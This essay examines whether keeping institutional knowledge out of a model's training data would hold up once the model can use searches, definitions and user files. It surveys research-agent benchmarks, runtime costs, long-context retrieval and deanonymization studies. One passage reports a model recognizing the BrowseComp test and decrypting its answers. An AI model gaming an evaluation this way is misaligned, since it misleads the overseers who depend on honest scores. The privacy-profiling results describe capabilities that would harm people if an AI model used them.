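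In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of a grammar book help a model translate. They separated the book's grammatical explanations from its translated example sentences and found that almost all of the improvement in translation came from the examples. Grammatical information was more useful for tasks about grammar itself, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed.

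These models also had the basic concepts. They knew what verbs and translations were, just as the models in CL-bench knew what laws were. If the result also holds for models that lack such concepts, the pump assistant might learn more from old permit applications and the decisions on them than from a legal dictionary. A developer who removed documents that define institutional terms but kept completed forms would then be removing the less useful documents.

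### Reading one permit rule

Suppose an engineer gives the assistant this rule:

> No person may install a pump that draws more than 5 liters per second from the district aquifer without a permit from the Water Office. The landowner must apply at least 60 days before work starts and pay the fee. The Office may refuse or set conditions. The permit ends if the land changes hands.

The assistant has to build several concepts to use it fully. The rule partly supplies some of them, and engineering texts probably supply rough equivalents of others.

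| Concept | What the rule supplies | What engineering texts probably supply |
|---|---|---|
| Flow limit | The figure and the aquifer | Everything else |
| Deadline | 60 days before work starts | Scheduling and dates |
| Permit | Work must wait for it, and the Office issues it | Interlocks, which stop a machine until some condition holds |
| Water Office | A name and a few powers | Operators and inspectors, but no body that acts through its staff |
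| Landowner | The party who must apply | A misleading sense, since the "owner" in a pump manual is often whoever maintains the pump |
| Fee | The duty to pay one | Perhaps costs, but not who receives money or why |
| Refusal and conditions | Both are possible | Pass or fail results, but no official with discretion |
| Land changing hands | It ends the permit | Nothing about sale or inheritance |
| Breaking the rule | Nothing | Physical limits, which nobody can break |

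A model can answer some questions with very little understanding of the concepts involved. Suppose work requires a permit that takes at least 60 days, and a user asks whether work can start on March 1 if the application goes in on January 10. The assistant can answer no because the dates are only 50 days apart in an ordinary year, even if it treats "permit" as an arbitrary label for something that takes at least 60 days.

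Now suppose a farmer rents the field from a cooperative and will run the pump. The cooperative has to apply, but an assistant that learned the word "owner" from pump manuals would probably name the farmer, and its answer would look as confident as the first one. Adding a sentence to the prompt to explain that the landowner is whoever may sell the land might correct the answer, but someone would first have to notice the mistake.

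The hardest gap is in the last row of the table. An interlock physically prevents a pump from running, but a pump without a permit can run until an inspector finds it. An assistant that treats the permit as an interlock would plan as if nobody could break the rule. This would make it fairly obedient and unlikely to look for loopholes, which is part of what advocates of exclusion want. But it would predict real water use poorly, because it would not expect any illegal pumps.

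### Building institutional concepts from simpler ones

The definition of a tiger that Shumailov and colleagues used takes a single step from features the model already has. Institutional concepts take several, but each step can use everyday or mathematical terms. Start with agents, which choose between actions, and let F(a, x) mean that a rule forbids agent a to do x. Agent a can still do x, but others may then penalize a. Simplified versions of the main concepts follow:

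- An office has authority over x if its declarations can change whether F(a, x) is true.
- A permit is a declaration by such an office that changes F(a, x) from true to false.
- Agent a owns a thing if the rules forbid every other agent to use it until a consents, and a can pass this position to someone else.
- In a contract, two agents each promise the other something, new rules forbid them to break these promises, and a third agent penalizes whoever does.

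A lawyer would find gaps in all of these, but they are enough to answer the question about the rented field. The cooperative applies because it can pass on the ownership and the farmer cannot.

A science and engineering corpus would also contain approximations of institutional concepts. In computing, a file has an owner, who can grant other users permission to change it, and a device holds its network address on a lease that expires. Someone filtering out institutions would be unlikely to remove operating-system manuals, so the model would still learn these words and part of the structure behind them. As with the interlock, the analogy fails at enforcement, because the operating system blocks forbidden changes. But even the idea of a rule that people can break is hard to keep out, since safety manuals warn operators not to bypass interlocks.

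It is less certain that a model could use such a chain of definitions reliably. Models get plenty of practice in mathematics with terms defined from earlier terms, yet on CL-bench most of the models solved fewer than 15 percent of the tasks that introduced a new mathematical formalism, about half the lowest score on regulations. The mathematical tasks may have been harder, but the gap could also have arisen because long familiarity with law helped the models with unfamiliar regulations. The pump assistant would not have that help.

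Definitions also leave out a lot of what people know about institutions. For example, an official has to decide whether digging a trench counts as starting work, and whether a company is a "person". The low scores on legal advice suggest that such judgments are difficult even for models that have read a lot of law. Past decisions could supply some of this knowledge, as the example sentences did for Kalamang. Training a model without these concepts therefore seems likely to offer the least protection when documents contain explicit rules with figures and deadlines, and more when a dispute calls for judgment. The protection would weaken as models improve and as users attach more worked cases.

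A developer could test whether a model can use documents whose basic concepts it lacks by comparing two models of the same size, trained the same way except that material about institutions was filtered out of one model's data. Both would answer questions about a set of invented permit rules, first with the rules alone, then with a glossary, and then with a dozen past decisions. If the filtered model did worse with the rules alone but matched the other once it had the glossary, missing concepts would be the likely cause, and a page of definitions would be enough to undo the exclusion.

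## Researching organizations and infrastructure with web search

An assistant with a search tool can look up the permit rule or a glossary itself instead of waiting for a user to supply them. Researchers have measured how much AI agents can find out about companies, people and infrastructure this way, but all the agents they tested already knew what companies and public bodies were.

### How the search loop works

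A deep-research agent keeps searching until it can answer a question. Chen, Faria and colleagues report in *DR Tulu 2* that one run during training often takes hundreds of searches.

Suppose an engineer asks an ordinary assistant, trained without any exclusions, who has to agree before a district replaces its pumping station. The assistant first searches for the station's owner. The district's website names a water board and mentions a building budget. The assistant notes both, lists what it still doesn't know, such as how much the board may spend without a vote and whether a regulator is involved, and searches for each missing fact. The minutes of a board meeting name an engineering contractor, and a search for the contractor turns up a tender notice with a price and a deadline. If two pages give different spending limits, the assistant looks for a newer or more official page.

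Much of the progress comes from finding names to search for. The assistant could search for the contractor only after it found the contractor's name in the minutes.

### Where institutional facts are public

Organizations leave records in many places, often because a law requires it. For a water utility, the main ones might be these:

| Source | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Company register | Legal owner and directors |
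| Annual reports and stock-exchange filings | Finances, subsidiaries, large customers |
| Tender and award notices | What the utility buys, from whom and at what price |
| Regulators' orders and permits | Which rules apply and who enforces them |
| Court records | Past disputes and who was responsible for what |
| Job advertisements | Departments, reporting lines, missing skills |
| Maps | Location and size of its sites |

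In *VADE*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 96,524 public files of the kind financial analysts use and 53,498 of the kind lawyers use, including statutes, court dockets and enforcement documents. For infrastructure, *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) combines company filings with energy statistics, environmental filings, a database of power plants and the public map OpenStreetMap.

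An organization that publishes little about itself may still appear in other people's documents. Fukada and Mizuno (2026), in *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs*, point out that suppliers advertise their important customers, local governments announce purchases, and trade magazines report investments. *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (2026) notes that financial registries often restrict access. Its system uses commercial databases when registry data is unavailable, and is designed to report gaps instead of guessing.

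### Finding one fact and analyzing a company

BrowseComp is a widely used test of how well AI systems find obscure facts on the web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), it has 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science, history and politics. People wrote the questions so that their short answers would be hard to find but easy to check, and confirmed that the models of the time could not solve them.

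Current models solve about nine in ten. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model in September 2026, reports scores of 91.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, ran its own test in August and measured 89.0 percent for Claude Opus 5.

These scores may overstate how well the models search. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers have leaked onto the web through papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model can find them. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted its answers. Two later versions of the test use fixed document collections, which keep newly leaked answers out of the search results. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) describes one, BrowseComp-Plus, as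 controlled but relatively small, and introduces the other, BrowseComp-Wikipedia, in which an agent must find the right page among tens of millions.

Understanding an organization takes more than finding one fact. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) describes two tests that require broader research. DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks in 22 fields, each requiring a full report. DeepConsult has 102 business queries on subjects such as market analysis and investment opportunities. Such reports are hard to grade because many different answers can be good.

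*VADE* makes open-ended questions easier to grade by preparing the answer first. One agent writes an analysis from public documents, and a second tries to reach the same conclusions from the same evidence without seeing the analysis. The question is written after both steps. Two reviewers with finance backgrounds checked 186 of the finance tasks, and 93.5 percent needed no substantive revision.

One task is about SouthState, an American bank whose reserve for bad loans rose by 33 percent in six months. An agent has to work out whether this means the bank's loans had become riskier, which requires finding its filings and separating the loans it acquired from the rest. Total lending rose by 39 percent over the same period, so the reserve fell from 1.37 to 1.31 percent of loans, and its growth does not show that the loans had become riskier. An agent that did not know what the reserve is for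 could find every figure and still get this wrong.

Six models passed between 19.4 and 66.4 percent of the finance tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed between 34 and 43 percent, less than half its score on BrowseComp. Strict grading explains part of the difference. The average task requires about 12 correct values or conclusions and lists eight errors, any one of which fails the answer. But 85.9 percent of the failed answers contained facts or inferences that the evidence did not support. Current agents are evidently much better at finding a fact about a company than at working out what a set of facts means.

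Training improves this kind of research. *VADE* trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on successful solutions to 400 of the finance tasks. The model's pass rate on 75 new tasks rose from 6.7 to 21.3 percent, and it also improved on four other finance benchmarks. A developer could not train the pump assistant this way without teaching it finance, but might get some of the same benefit by training it on engineering research tasks instead.

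Public bodies get less attention than companies. *AI-Voyager* (2026) includes a benchmark of 360 questions about AI legislation and city policy, and in 120 of them the system has to find the relevant bills itself. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 1,300 benchmark papers and found no benchmark that met all four of its criteria: being realistic, being specific to the public sector, covering whole processes, and being scored in ways that suit public bodies. A high score on BrowseComp is therefore weak evidence that an agent could work out how a particular permit office operates.

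### Mapping companies and infrastructure

Other researchers have used language models to map whole industries. Most of their systems are fixed pipelines, where people decide the steps in advance and the model mainly reads.

Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, looked for supply, partnership and ownership links on 170 million archived webpages from semiconductor firms. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and produced a network of more than 1,300 firms. According to human labels, 88 percent of the pages the model flagged described a business relationship, and the model found 70 percent of all the pages that described one.

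The team also compared its supply links with those in S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. Among firms that appeared in both, the websites yielded 1,692 links and the database had 3,031, but only 380 were the same. The database lacked about 78 percent of the website links, though some of these may be mistakes, and the website data lacked about 87 percent of the database's links.

Fukada and Mizuno searched for the suppliers and customers of 130,685 Chinese firms, most of them not listed on a stock exchange. To save money, their model read only the short summaries in search results. For listed firms, it still found 9.3 times as many relationships as a database of official disclosures, which usually cover only a firm's largest suppliers and customers. In a sample of 100 firms, reading the full pages produced almost 20 times as many relationships as the summaries, but required 251 times as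 much input. These figures do not show how many of the relationships were real.

Maps like these can also stay current. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an automated system that regularly collects news, press releases and company blogs to extract relationships between AI companies.

Physical infrastructure leaves a public record too. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) inventories 9,946 data centers, drawing on 14,939 webpages from operators, governments, utilities and other sources. The researchers had more difficulty establishing which of them run AI. Only 181 of the 451 candidate records they examined contained specific enough evidence. They classed facilities without such evidence as unresolved, because a site may run AI even if nobody has published that it does.

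### Profiling people from public sources

Research on an organization often includes finding out who holds a particular position. Investigators call research from public material open-source intelligence. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), investigators first used language models for individual tasks, such as summarizing reports or extracting names, while people ran the rest of the investigation.

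By 2024 an agent could do the whole search for a simple profile. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of personalized deceptive emails with 101 recruited participants. The researchers' tool used GPT-4o to search for public information about participants and usually stopped after two to five sources. Of the profiles, 88 percent were accurate and useful, 8 percent described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4 percent described the wrong person. The researchers also wrote four profiles by hand, taking an average of 23 minutes each. The automated process cost about four cents per person, including the email. But participants had already given their affiliation and field of work, which made the right person easy to find.

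In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the much harder task of identifying people without being told their names. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles, then removed the direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 226 (67 percent) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each search cost between one and four dollars. The team estimates that the agent did in minutes what could take a human investigator hours.

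People who openly link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous. The agent was less successful in two small tests on Reddit, another forum, where it identified 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had posted about their careers. Lermen and colleagues think the main change is the cost of identifying people, because a skilled investigator would recognize the same clues.

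The models may also have seen some of the forum posts in training. They did better when they reasoned for longer, which suggests that memory does not fully explain their results. Whether a model remembered a person or found them makes little difference to that person's privacy. It matters more for estimating what a model trained without such knowledge could do, because that model could only use what it found.

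### What the agents knew before they searched

All these systems had learned about institutions in training, and the researchers often gave them more information. Köse and colleagues started with a list of 21,000 firms from a business database and told the model which kinds of relationship to look for. Fukada and Mizuno wrote the search terms themselves. The results therefore give a rough upper limit on what an equally able model without institutional knowledge could learn from search, but they do not show that it would search for institutions without being told to.

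The pump assistant differs from an ordinary model first in what it searches for. Suppose an engineer asks each for a pump that will draw six liters per second from the district aquifer, and doesn't mention permits. An ordinary model might search for a district limit on extraction. The pump assistant would not, because it has no concept of a permit.

The assistant might still find the rule by accident. Rules about pumps contain flow rates, well depths and the names of aquifers, because those are what they regulate. A search for the aquifer's depth could easily return the Water Office's page, with the permit requirement just below the figure. The assistant might take the depth and ignore the rest, or it might notice the limit of five liters per second and search for the unfamiliar word beside it.

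*How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (Akinpelu, Abbas et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 243 tasks about American electricity markets, including questions about regulations, tariffs and the fees for connecting a power plant to the grid. Some tasks come in two versions. One pair is about the requirements for taking part in a grid-balancing service in California, and only one of the two versions names the manual that contains them. Comparing the versions can measure how much it helps an agent to know where the answer is. But both versions name the grid operator and reveal that it has requirements. For the pump assistant, the difficult version would be a user who only wants to connect a battery and does not mention that anyone sets conditions.

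Checking sources also takes institutional knowledge. Fukada and Mizuno used lists of government, stock-exchange and financial news sites to label each result by type of website. The pump assistant would have no obvious reason to trust the Water Office over a pump seller who claims small pumps need no approval. It could count how many pages agree, but ten sellers may have copied the same mistake.

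The assistant would also have trouble noticing what its searches had missed. The researchers who counted data centers knew that a site might run AI without public disclosure, so they could record the question as open. Similarly, a model that has learned that a project may need a permit can keep searching or report the gap if it finds no permit requirement. Without that background, it would have no reason to look for one, and its plan for the pump would seem complete even if the requirement were missing.

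This ignorance may not last long once the assistant starts to notice institutional terms, since each search can supply words for the next. Nobody appears to have measured how many searches a model without these concepts would need. A user could shorten the process considerably by asking which approvals the pump requires, which would give the assistant a word to search for from the start.

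## What knowledge gathered at runtime costs, and where it falls short

Once the pump assistant has the word "permit", it can look up the rest. But every search and page costs money and takes time, and the assistant has to start again in the next session unless it keeps notes. A model that learned the same facts in training can use them at once, in every session. Excluding knowledge of institutions from training could therefore slow a system down even if it can still acquire that knowledge later. How much it slows down depends on the price and reliability of the information it gathers.

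### The price of looking things up

Suppose a task requires S searches at price s and N tokens of reading at price p. Somebody also waits a time T for the results, and each hour of waiting costs w. The cost of one task is then

C = sS + pN + wT.

The alternative is to pay a one-off sum F to train the facts into the weights, which pays off after F/C tasks.

A task might depend on 20 facts that each take one search and one webpage to find. Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Pricing* both list web search at $10 per 1,000 searches. Anthropic puts an average webpage at about 2,500 tokens, so the pages add up to 50,000 tokens. But the agent rereads its whole context at every step, which adds another 475,000 tokens. Providers reduce the price of rereading by caching, which means they store the processed text and charge less when the same text is sent again.

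F is harder to estimate, because a model learns little from training directly on a small collection of documents. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) used a collection of about a million tokens, the equivalent of 400 webpages. Training on the collection itself did little, but training on varied text generated from it produced steady gains as the generated text grew to 455 million tokens.

Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists prices for reading text with open models and for training those same models, including two from the Chinese company Moonshot. The calculations below assume the model being trained also generates the training text. They leave out waiting time and some smaller costs, such as the cost of the tokens the agent writes as it works.

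| | Kimi-K2.6 | Kimi-K3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 20 searches | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Reading 50,000 new tokens | $0.11 | $0.30 |
| Rereading 475,000 cached tokens | $0.21 | $0.57 |
| **One task at runtime** | **$0.52** | **$1.07** |
| Generating 455 million tokens | $2,498 | $11,375 |
| Training on them | $2,202 | $14,560 |
| **One-off training cost** | **$4,700** | **$25,935** |
| **Tasks needed to break even** | **about 9,000** | **about 24,200** |

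Waiting can cost more than the fees. If each search and page takes ten seconds, 20 in a row take 200 seconds. Having an engineer who costs $60 an hour wait that long adds $3.33, over six times the Kimi-K2.6 fees. Training would then pay off after about 1,200 tasks. An agent can save time by running some searches at once, but not those that depend on earlier results.

The comparison makes assumptions that favor training: that the trained model needs no further searches, that the facts never change, and that this training service suits the job. Huynh (2026) notes in *Tinker Model Pricing* that Thinking Machines trains only a small set of added weights, and considers this unsuitable for teaching a model very large amounts of new material. Huynh works for Beam, which rents out hardware for full training, and estimates that renting is four to five times cheaper for a small model. Training may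 not be an option for customers of the strongest models. OpenAI, for example, does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra, so customers can add private knowledge only at runtime.

Caching helps most when many questions concern one long document. Anthropic charges $0.80 for Claude Fable 5.2 to read a 100,000-token handbook. Reading it once and storing it for an hour costs $1.60, and each further reading in that hour costs $0.02. Twenty questions within the hour therefore cost $1.98 in reading fees instead of $16.

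The price of having a model read text has mostly fallen. Anthropic charges $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4 and $4 for the newer Opus 5.5. Prices can also rise for a while. Huynh reports that Thinking Machines raised its reading prices by about 50 percent in July 2026. But at around a dollar per task, cost does little to keep a system from learning about institutions.

### Twenty facts at 95 percent

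Errors are a bigger obstacle. If an agent finds each fact correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all n facts right with probability pⁿ. With 20 facts and 95 percent reliability, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. To get all 20 right nine times out of ten, the agent would need to be about 99.5 percent reliable on each fact.

Real errors are often related. If a single outdated handbook causes all the agent's mistakes, they occur together, and the chance of a flawless result can be as high as 95 percent. But an early mistake can also cause later ones. An agent that starts with the wrong owner for a pumping station will look up the wrong organization's budget, board and spending limit.

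Checking helps because the agent no longer has to rely on its first answer. Suppose a check catches nine in ten wrong facts without rejecting any right ones, and a second search is again correct 95 percent of the time. Each fact is then right with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95, about 99.3 percent, and all 20 are right about 86 percent of the time. The check has to use something other than the page that led to the mistake, such as a source that did not copy from it or a total that should match its parts. Searches cost a few cents each, so an agent can afford to look up everything twice.

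The same arithmetic applies to facts a model recalls from its weights, but an agent that looked them up can at least return to the page.

### Finding the right sentence in a long text

After 20 searches, the agent must still find the right sentence in everything it has read. Current models rarely fail at this when the question is simple. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models at lengths up to 64,000 tokens, and all recalled 98 to 100 percent of the facts. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash answered every question that depended on a single passage, even in texts of a million characters, or roughly 250,000 tokens.

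OpenAI's eight-needle test is harder because the model must find a particular passage among eight similar ones hidden in a long conversation. The older GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 percent at a million tokens, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M-Token Context*. The programmer Simon Willison reports 96.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra at lengths between 512,000 and a million tokens.

Some models still do worse when the relevant passage is in the middle of the context. *General Decision Models* (2026) found this in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 with contexts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The effect varies widely between models. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96 percent on math problems at the end of a 64,000-token context and 8 percent on problems in the middle, while DeepSeek-V3.2 showed no drop.

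Long inputs can also lead models to make things up. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, and median accuracy fell by 10.4 points as inputs grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. One model, GLM 4.5 Air, invented answers about things not in the documents 3.4 percent of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12.4 percent at 128,000. A model that does this when reading a procurement code might name an office that does not exist.

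A model's ability to retrieve a fact from a text may depend more on the content of the surrounding text than on its length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer texts and asked small open models for the code. One model with 1.5 billion weights kept an accuracy of at least 96 percent with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text. When Liu filled the same space with similar sentences, its accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent. Almost all the loss came from sentences that gave a different code for the same river.

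Part of the loss was unavoidable because nothing in these texts marked one code as correct. Even a perfect reader would give each of two codes a probability of one half. In texts of about 2,000 tokens with one rival sentence, the model gave the correct code roughly a quarter of its original probability. Institutional documents contain many such rivals, including last year's spending limit and the limit in the next district. A reader can usually tell from dates and names which one applies, but only if the reader knows that a new resolution replaces an old one.

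Liu disputes a result from *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), which reported that models failed long tasks even after finding all the evidence, including when the extra text was invisible to them. When Liu hid text by the same method, accuracy in the river test fell by 46 points, although the same text did no harm when visible. Hiding text leaves models with a gap in position that does not occur in their training. Length may still harm reasoning, since blank padding lowered a small model's score on exam questions from 59.1 to 36 percent.

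Tasks that require following connections through a long text remain harder than finding one fact. Agentpedia cites results from Anthropic on a test of tracing links in a large network. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, and the older Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a similar test, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71 to 60 percent between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens, a change small enough to be chance. Its score was far from perfect even at the shortest length, so the difficulty of the task seems to limit it more than length does. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) supports this view, since leading models did well on its basic tasks but their scores fell sharply as the tasks became more complex.

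The context also has a fixed size. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) estimates that a million tokens hold about 36,000 structured facts, ample for one district's purchasing rules but perhaps too few for years of projects. A system that runs out of room has to summarize older material, which loses detail. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that repeated rewriting does further damage. An agent can avoid much of this by keeping the original pages and rereading them, which now takes few resources.

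### Combining facts and generalizing from them

Deeper knowledge includes conclusions that no document states. One page might show that the district owns a pumping station, and another that the council approves the district's purchases. A model has to combine the two facts to work out who approves a new pump for the station.

Training facts into the weights does not ensure that a model can combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned four models on invented facts and asked questions that required two facts learned separately. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly, but they answered these questions well only when they wrote out the intermediate step. Without it, their answers were no better than chance.

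*Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that even models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, had barely begun to answer the simplest two-step questions without writing out their reasoning. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Current models usually write out their reasoning, so this rarely keeps them from answering, but the finding weakens the idea that knowledge in the weights is automatically better connected than knowledge from a search.

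Models can even generalize better from information in their context than from fine-tuning on it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave models invented information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models sometimes generalized surprisingly narrowly, while models with the same information in context drew more of the inferences it supported. Adding such inferences to the training data made fine-tuning more effective.

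A later paper, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), found the two methods more evenly matched. It taught models artificial languages with exact grammar rules. Fine-tuning worked better on new strings like those in the training examples, and the two methods did equally well on less familiar kinds. The results of in-context learning varied more with the symbols a language used, even when the rules were the same.

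Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, derive a general rule for comparing the two. They measure how many bits new data save a model in predicting the answer to a question, where one bit means doubling the right answer's probability. On average,

bits saved = information stored about the question + correction of the model's prior expectations − loss in using what is stored.

When the data fits in the context window, no information is lost, so the last term is the only source of loss. Fine-tuning on the same data can therefore improve on reading it in context by at most that loss. The loss is probably small for an ordinary model reading a clear permit rule. It could be large for the pump assistant, which may have the rule in its context but lack the background concepts needed to use it. In that case, training could help a lot.

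Whether training or context works better also depends on the amount of data. In Chlon and Huang's test on the air pressure around wing shapes, a model trained on 128 designs did better in every run than one that read them in context. With 32 designs, the model that read them in context did better in two runs out of three. By analogy, a handful of purchasing rules may work best in the prompt, while thousands of past permit decisions may be worth training on.

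### Questions the assistant does not raise

A larger budget allows more searches, but only for questions the assistant thinks to ask. Suppose it raises each of the 20 necessary questions with probability 95 percent and answers those it raises correctly 95 percent of the time. If all these events are independent, its chance of producing a complete and correct plan is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. Even if it answered every question it raised correctly, that chance would be only about 36 percent.

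A model could partly get around this by reading a whole 400-page district website, which would cost about $8 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. It could then come across the permit rule without searching for it. It would still have to recognize that the rule applied to its pump, and it could not prove that nothing was missing, however much it read.

While the assistant works alone, it will probably keep missing questions it should ask, since lower prices and longer contexts don't help it identify them. But a single page listing the people who can usually stop a construction project would fill much of this gap.

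### Know-how that nobody writes down

Some knowledge of institutions is not in any document. An experienced contractor may know that the Water Office works faster if somebody phones first, or that the council avoids large purchases before an election. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot fully put into words. Officials and contractors also keep quiet about things they could easily explain, because the information is embarrassing or gives them an advantage.

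Records contain some evidence of such habits. Application and decision dates show how long the Water Office really takes, and minutes show which purchases the council keeps postponing. There may be more of this evidence if more organizations transcribe their meetings, but people can still choose what to say on the record.

An ordinary model lacks this local know-how too, so leaving institutions out of training makes little difference here. The assistant could learn the local habits only by dealing with the office over time, or from a user who happens to mention them. But an ordinary model has learned how offices work in general from many complaints, memoirs and news reports, including that deadlines slip and officials bend rules. The assistant would find this hard to look up, because no single page contains it.

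## What task descriptions and user-supplied files reveal

Users also pass on knowledge of institutions without meaning to, because every task comes from somebody with a purpose. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even a seemingly independent task leaks a little about its origins in human motivations. Their example is designing a mass transit system, which is hard to specify without describing the people who will ride it. A planner might have to supply expected passenger numbers. If these peak every morning and evening on five days out of seven, an AI system could infer that most of the city keeps a common schedule, even if the data contains nothing about work.

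### Stated facts and clues

Some leaks are explicit. Suppose an engineer forwards an email thread to the pump assistant because one message contains a flow measurement. The thread also contains job titles, a street address and a reminder that the finance office has to sign before anyone places an order. An attached drawing names the client and the people who checked and approved it. The drawing's metadata, the hidden information that software stores with a file, may include the author's company, and a photograph of the site may include its coordinates. The assistant can now read most of an approval chain without having to infer it.

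Other leaks require inference. A completion date of September 30 may point to American federal money, because the federal budget year ends that day. A requirement that materials meet NSF/ANSI 61, an American standard for drinking-water equipment, also points to the United States. If no part may weigh more than 25 kilograms, people will probably carry the pump to the site.

Each inference depends on knowledge that the text does not contain. A model that has never learned that governments have budget years will treat September 30 as an ordinary date. Interpreting the weight limit requires only a rough idea of what a person can lift, which any safety manual would include.

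### Finding the country from a pump specification

If a request is equally likely to come from any of 200 countries, identifying the country takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information. Each bit halves the possibilities, so a clue that narrows the list from N countries to n provides log₂(N/n) bits.

Suppose a brief in Spanish asks for a pump whose control unit plugs into an ordinary wall socket at 220 volts and 60 hertz. The counts below are rough.

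| Clue | Countries left | Bits gained | Background knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – | – |
| Mains frequency of 60 hertz | 35 | 2.5 | Which countries' grids run at 60 hertz |
| 220 volts at the wall socket | 10 | 1.8 | Which of those countries use the higher voltage |
| Brief in Spanish | 1 (Peru) | 3.3 | Where people speak Spanish |
| Dates with the day before the month | 1 | 0 | How each country writes dates |

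The date format adds no information here because Spanish speakers usually put the day first. It would be more useful in an English brief, where it could suggest that the brief didn't come from the United States.

The answer could still be wrong, because a Spanish company might be working in the Philippines, which has the same mains supply. Voltage can also vary within a country. Larger machines in Mexico often run on 220 volts, although household sockets there supply about 127.

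Much of the background knowledge would remain after institutions were excluded from the training data, because motor catalogs list voltages and frequencies by country. The pump assistant might therefore correctly conclude that the pump is for Peru. An ordinary model could then recall that Peru has a national water authority that licenses groundwater use, whereas the pump assistant would know little about Peru beyond its name, power grid and mountains. But a search for groundwater pumps in Peru could easily return the licensing rules.

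Peru has roughly 1,900 districts, so finding the right one would take about 11 more bits of information. A site altitude of 3,400 meters would exclude the coast and the lowland forest, and the depth and chemistry of the groundwater could narrow the list further.

### What models infer from ordinary text

Most of the evidence on such inferences concerns people. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked language models to infer eight attributes of the writers, including location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 percent of the time overall, ranging from 62.5 percent for income to 97.8 percent for sex. The researchers checked the guesses against their own labels, so the scores measure agreement with careful human readers.

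"Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models" includes an example in which a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this maneuver. A model that had never read about this local traffic rule could not have inferred the writer's location from the comment.

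In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether models could name a person outright. They generated 822 interviews about using AI at work, based on public information about real people, and removed the direct identifiers. The best models identified 47 to 48 percent of the people with web search. Three open models identified 15 to 28 percent without search, so part of the risk came from what the models had learned in training. With search, the main difficulty was finding a page about the right person. When the right name appeared in the results, the models chose it 91 percent of the time. All these people had publicized themselves online, which makes them easier to find than most.

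Technical content can be enough to identify someone. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent redacted interviews with scientists. The agent matched descriptions of their methods and equipment to published papers, and the team confirmed six identifications. An unusual pump specification could likewise identify a project if the client had published a similar specification in a tender notice.

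Models also make such connections when nobody asks for them. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one anonymized, that had exactly one person in common. They asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write many reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70 to 80 percent of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 0 to 25 percent.

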